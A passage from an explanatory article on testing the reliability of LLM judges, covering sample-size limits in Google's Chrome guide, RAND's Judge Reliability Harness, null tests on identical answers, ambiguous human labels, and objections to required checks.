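*Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, a separate Google guide from Chrome for Developers, recommends 30 to 50 examples with human labels, more of them failures than passes, and suggests a target of 85% agreement. The developer then checks that repeated runs give the same verdict, and finally tests the judge on 20 new examples.

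This is a sensible start for a small project, but the numbers support only weak conclusions. With the guide's example of 10 passes and 20 failures, a judge that marks everything as a failure agrees with people 67% of the time. A judge that gets 17 of the 20 exam questions right meets the 85% target, but its true accuracy could be anywhere from 62% to 97%. Even a perfect 20 shows only that accuracy is probably above 86%. The guide also recommends bootstrapping, which estimates how uncertain the score is by drawing many random samples from the same examples, but this can't reveal faults that none of the examples contain.

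RAND's Judge Reliability Harness covers more of the eight tests than these guides do. Besides the repeats, edits and reversed answers described earlier, it generates examples for every score level on a graded scale, which would expose a judge that gives nearly everything a 4. People can accept, edit or reject each test item. The agent records needed this review, as reviewers changed 14 of the 16 planted violations. The published experiments used only 10 to 16 items per test, far too few to check a judge against a 5% limit.

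None of these four includes a test with identical or blank answers, so a judge could satisfy all of them without anyone measuring its false preference rate. This is partly because the Chrome guide and the RAND harness mainly cover judges that see one answer at a time. Usami and colleagues' procedure includes such tests but no cosmetic perturbations.

### When people would accept more than one verdict

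Some pairs have more than one reasonable verdict, so a judge that disagrees with the human label isn't always wrong. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when testers ignore this. It distinguishes forced choice, where a rater picks one option, from a response set, where the rater marks every option that seems reasonable.

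Suppose ten people compare a short answer with a more detailed one, and all ten would accept either "tie" or "the detailed one is better" as a verdict. If each has to pick one verdict, eight might choose the detailed answer and two a tie. The majority label is then "detailed", and a judge that calls a tie is marked wrong even though every rater would accept its verdict.

Guerdan and colleagues express this as

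O = F(Eθ).

Here θ gives the share of people who would accept each set of options after careful thought, E describes their mistakes, F describes how people pick one option from a set, and O is the resulting split of forced choices. Different opinions can produce the same O. The 8–2 split would also have occurred if eight people had accepted only "detailed" and two had accepted only "tie". A judge's F may also differ from people's, so a judge can share people's opinions and still seem to disagree with them.

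The effect can change which judge a tester selects. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate the toxicity of online comments. The judge they selected with the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one they selected when they allowed for ambiguity.

A false preference on identical text is always a failure, because no reasonable person could defend a winner. Some failures on equal-quality pairs and positive controls deserve leniency, because the right verdict may be ambiguous. Testers can ask several people to mark every verdict they would accept, then use a pair as a null test only if they accept nothing but a tie, and as a positive control only if they accept nothing but the same single winner. The remaining pairs can be scored separately, counting the judge as right if it gives any verdict that people accept.

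This selection makes the tests fairer but easier, because it removes the most debatable pairs. A judge's error rate on the clear pairs may understate how arbitrary its verdicts are on the rest. Swapping the order can also test the debatable pairs, because a judge that reverses its verdict after the swap depends on position, even if people would accept either verdict.

### Objections to required checks

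Setting the pass marks in advance prevents testers from choosing convenient ones afterward, even if the exact values are arbitrary. Usami and colleagues call their own limits, a false preference rate below 5% and a success rate of at least 75%, working rules. With the strict prompt, Qwen3.6 narrowly missed the second limit because the lower bound on its success rate was 74.5%. That is no reason to treat it as fundamentally different from a judge at 75.5%. Reporting the counts lets readers apply their own limits.

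Judges might also pass because they recognize the test. Usami and colleagues drew their pairs from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, and can't rule out that it was in the judges' training data. Memorized labels could inflate scores on the positive controls, and identical pairs are easy to recognize. Testers can reduce both problems by building pairs from their own recent, unpublished material and mixing them with ordinary comparisons. They should also rely more on equal answers in different words than on exact copies.

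No study has shown that these checks lead to better decisions, which is the most serious objection to them. Usami and colleagues say that their audit "has not been shown to reduce deployment loss". A judge could pass every check and still pick the worse model, or fail a null test and still produce a good ranking if its errors cancel out. A direct test would have some teams choose judges only by how well they agree with people, while other teams also use the full procedure. People who don't know which judge was used would then compare the models that each group selected or trained.

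Until someone runs that experiment, the reasons to use the checks are that they cost little and have exposed specific faults. Usami and colleagues ran 612 comparisons through Qwen2.5-32B in under five minutes. Human labels cost far more, so a team with little money can start with the tests that don't need them: valid output, identical and blank text, canned answers, spacing changes, truncated answers and repeats.

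Usami and colleagues warn that people may mistake a passed audit for certification and use it to justify automating decisions that need human oversight. A report makes that mistake less likely if it lists the tasks, the configuration and the number of pairs behind each result, rather than just "passed".
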